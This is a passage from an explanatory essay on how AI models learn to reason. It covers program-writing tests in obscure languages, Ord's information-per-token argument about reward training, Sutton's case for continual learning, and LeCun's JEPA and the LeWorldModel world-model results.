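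Earlier scaling probably still helped reasoning models succeed. Patel points out that reinforcement learning works only if the model already has some chance of producing the right solution, and Hanna and Corrado's analysis of thinking leads to a similar condition. A larger model with more knowledge will meet this condition for more tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this dependence on knowledge as a weakness, because models reason well only in domains that their training covered and where they could check their answers exactly. It adds that human reasoning has no such limit. But people also rely heavily on what they know. The players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment took 11 times as long once the familiar cues were gone.

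Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, tried to separate reasoning from knowledge. They asked models to write very simple programs in two obscure programming languages, and explained all the rules in the prompt. One language has only eight commands, and in the other, Befunge, the computer follows a path across a grid of symbols. The table gives the share of correct programs for printing a two-letter word:

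| Model | Eight-command language, ten examples | Befunge, one example | Befunge, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 7% | 19% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 10% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 1% | 15% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 32 billion | 2% | 8% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 72% | 100% |
| o1 | 65% | 70% | 93% |

In the eight-command language, o1's training in reasoning helped a lot, but model size made little difference. In Befunge, the larger Llama model did far better with one example, while o1 had no advantage over GPT-4o. Every model failed almost completely on harder tasks, such as sorting five items or computing factorials. The scores suggest that neither size nor training in reasoning helps in every case, though they don't indicate what current models can do, since the models tested date from 2024.

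Han and colleagues conclude that developers should use rewards from the start when training networks to reason, because imitating human text may lock the networks into poor habits. They trained agents to play Go on a small board and found that learning from human games first restricted what an agent later explored. Starting from scratch is easier in Go than in language, because even random players finish games and one of them wins, while a model that picks at random from 40,000 tokens will practically never write a correct proof. Han and colleagues accept that starting from scratch in ordinary language isn't feasible, and propose beginning with artificial tasks that use far fewer symbols. They would also change the architecture so that the reasoning network handles only a little text at a time and retrieves facts from a separate memory.

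### One bit for a million tokens

Ord's essay is mainly about how inefficient it is to train a model by reward. In pre-training, the model gets information from every token. Ord estimates this at 16 bits per token at most, and about 3 bits for most of the training, because the model can already partly predict the next word. In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks, the model writes a long chain of tokens and then receives only a pass or a fail, which is at most one bit. With 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or at least 30,000 times less than the 3 bits in pre-training. Agents that work on longer tasks may write over a million tokens per attempt, and would then get at least 3 million times less information per token than in pre-training.

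An attempt provides the full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the result provides on average

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits,

which is 0.47 bits for a 10% chance and only 0.08 bits for a 1% chance.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on several assumptions, most of which Ord discusses. A score for partial success can provide more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. The figures are also upper limits, so a model may learn less in either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others, because whether an attempt succeeded always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly ever does.

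His count also leaves out the information an agent receives before the final reward. An agent in a game or at a computer terminal sees a result after every action. Training only on the final reward doesn't require the agent to predict those results, but RWML rewards it for predicting each one. The results are like the lights on the lock, which only some learners could use. The limit of one bit therefore applies to training only on the final reward, and an agent that learns a world model can get around it. The limit also doesn't apply to in-context learning, in which the agent can use everything it has observed.

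Ord suspects that learning from so little information makes models very good at what they practise but adds little general ability. He notes that in DeepMind's early work on Atari, training a network on one game usually made it harder for the network to learn another. AdA is evidence against this view, because it learned from reward and carried the ability over to new tasks, though only after practising on an enormous variety of other tasks.

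### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton, who designed Dyna, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that no amount of scaling will remove the need for an architecture that lets an agent learn continually from its own experience. He said that language models learn to predict what a person would say instead of what will happen, and that they have no goal by which to judge their own actions. They also stop learning when their training ends.

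Patel replied that imitating people gives a model a starting point from which it can learn by reward. The first part of Sutton's objection has also become weaker since then, because RWML and *Qwen-AgentWorld* train language models to predict what an environment will do and check the predictions against real results.

The point about continual learning is harder to answer. A model loses what it learned in context when the context ends, unless a program saves it. Schema's program preserved a rule about sliding on ice for almost 25,000 actions, so written records can work well for knowledge that fits into rules or notes. But a skill such as balancing a pole, or a feel for which moves in Go are promising, is difficult to write down, and networks normally acquire it through changes to their weights. Test-time training changes the weights of existing networks, so continual learning may not require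 a new architecture either. However, the competition systems used it on short puzzles, which is much easier than learning for months without losing earlier skills.

### Predicting a description of the world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine should learn a world model from what it observes and then plan with it. In 2022, he proposed a design for this called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). As in Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, an encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, and a predictor works out the next list from the current one and the action. The list doesn't have to contain enough detail to reconstruct the image.

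This design has an obvious way to cheat. If the encoder turned every image into the same list, all predictions would be correct and worthless. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, prevent this by training the encoder and predictor together to minimise

prediction error + λ · (departure of the lists from a bell-shaped spread)

The second part is large when the lists bunch together, and λ sets its weight. Developers have to tune only λ, compared with six settings in PLDM, an earlier model of the same type.

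The agent plans from an image of the goal. It tries 300 random sequences of actions in the model and keeps the 30 that should end closest to the goal. It then generates 300 new sequences similar to those, and repeats this up to 30 times. Planning takes less than a second, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, which uses a large vision network already trained on about 124 million images.

Maes and colleagues compared the three models on four simulated tasks. LeWorldModel did best at pushing a T-shaped block into position, where its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's, and at moving a two-jointed arm to a target. DINO-WM was slightly better than LeWorldModel at placing a cube with a robot arm. LeWorldModel did worst of the three on the simplest task, walking from one room to another, possibly because such a simple environment varies too little to produce the spread that training requires.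 LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly appeared somewhere else, but didn't rise significantly when an object changed colour. An agent could use a sharp rise in error as a sign that its model has failed.

These results are encouraging for JEPA as a way to learn world models, but they are weak evidence that reasoning requires a new kind of network. Both parts of LeWorldModel are Transformers, and it did about as well when the team replaced the encoder with an older type of image network. It differs from a language model mainly in what it learns to predict and how it uses the predictions. The comparison also included no language model, so it can't show that one would have done worse.

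LeWorldModel doesn't yet learn from few trials either. It trained separately for each task on at least 10,000 recorded episodes. The task with the T-shaped block used 20,000, which contain almost 4 million steps. The goals were close, typically a situation that occurred 25 steps later in the same recording. Maes and colleagues suggest that first training on large and varied collections of video could reduce the data each new environment requires.
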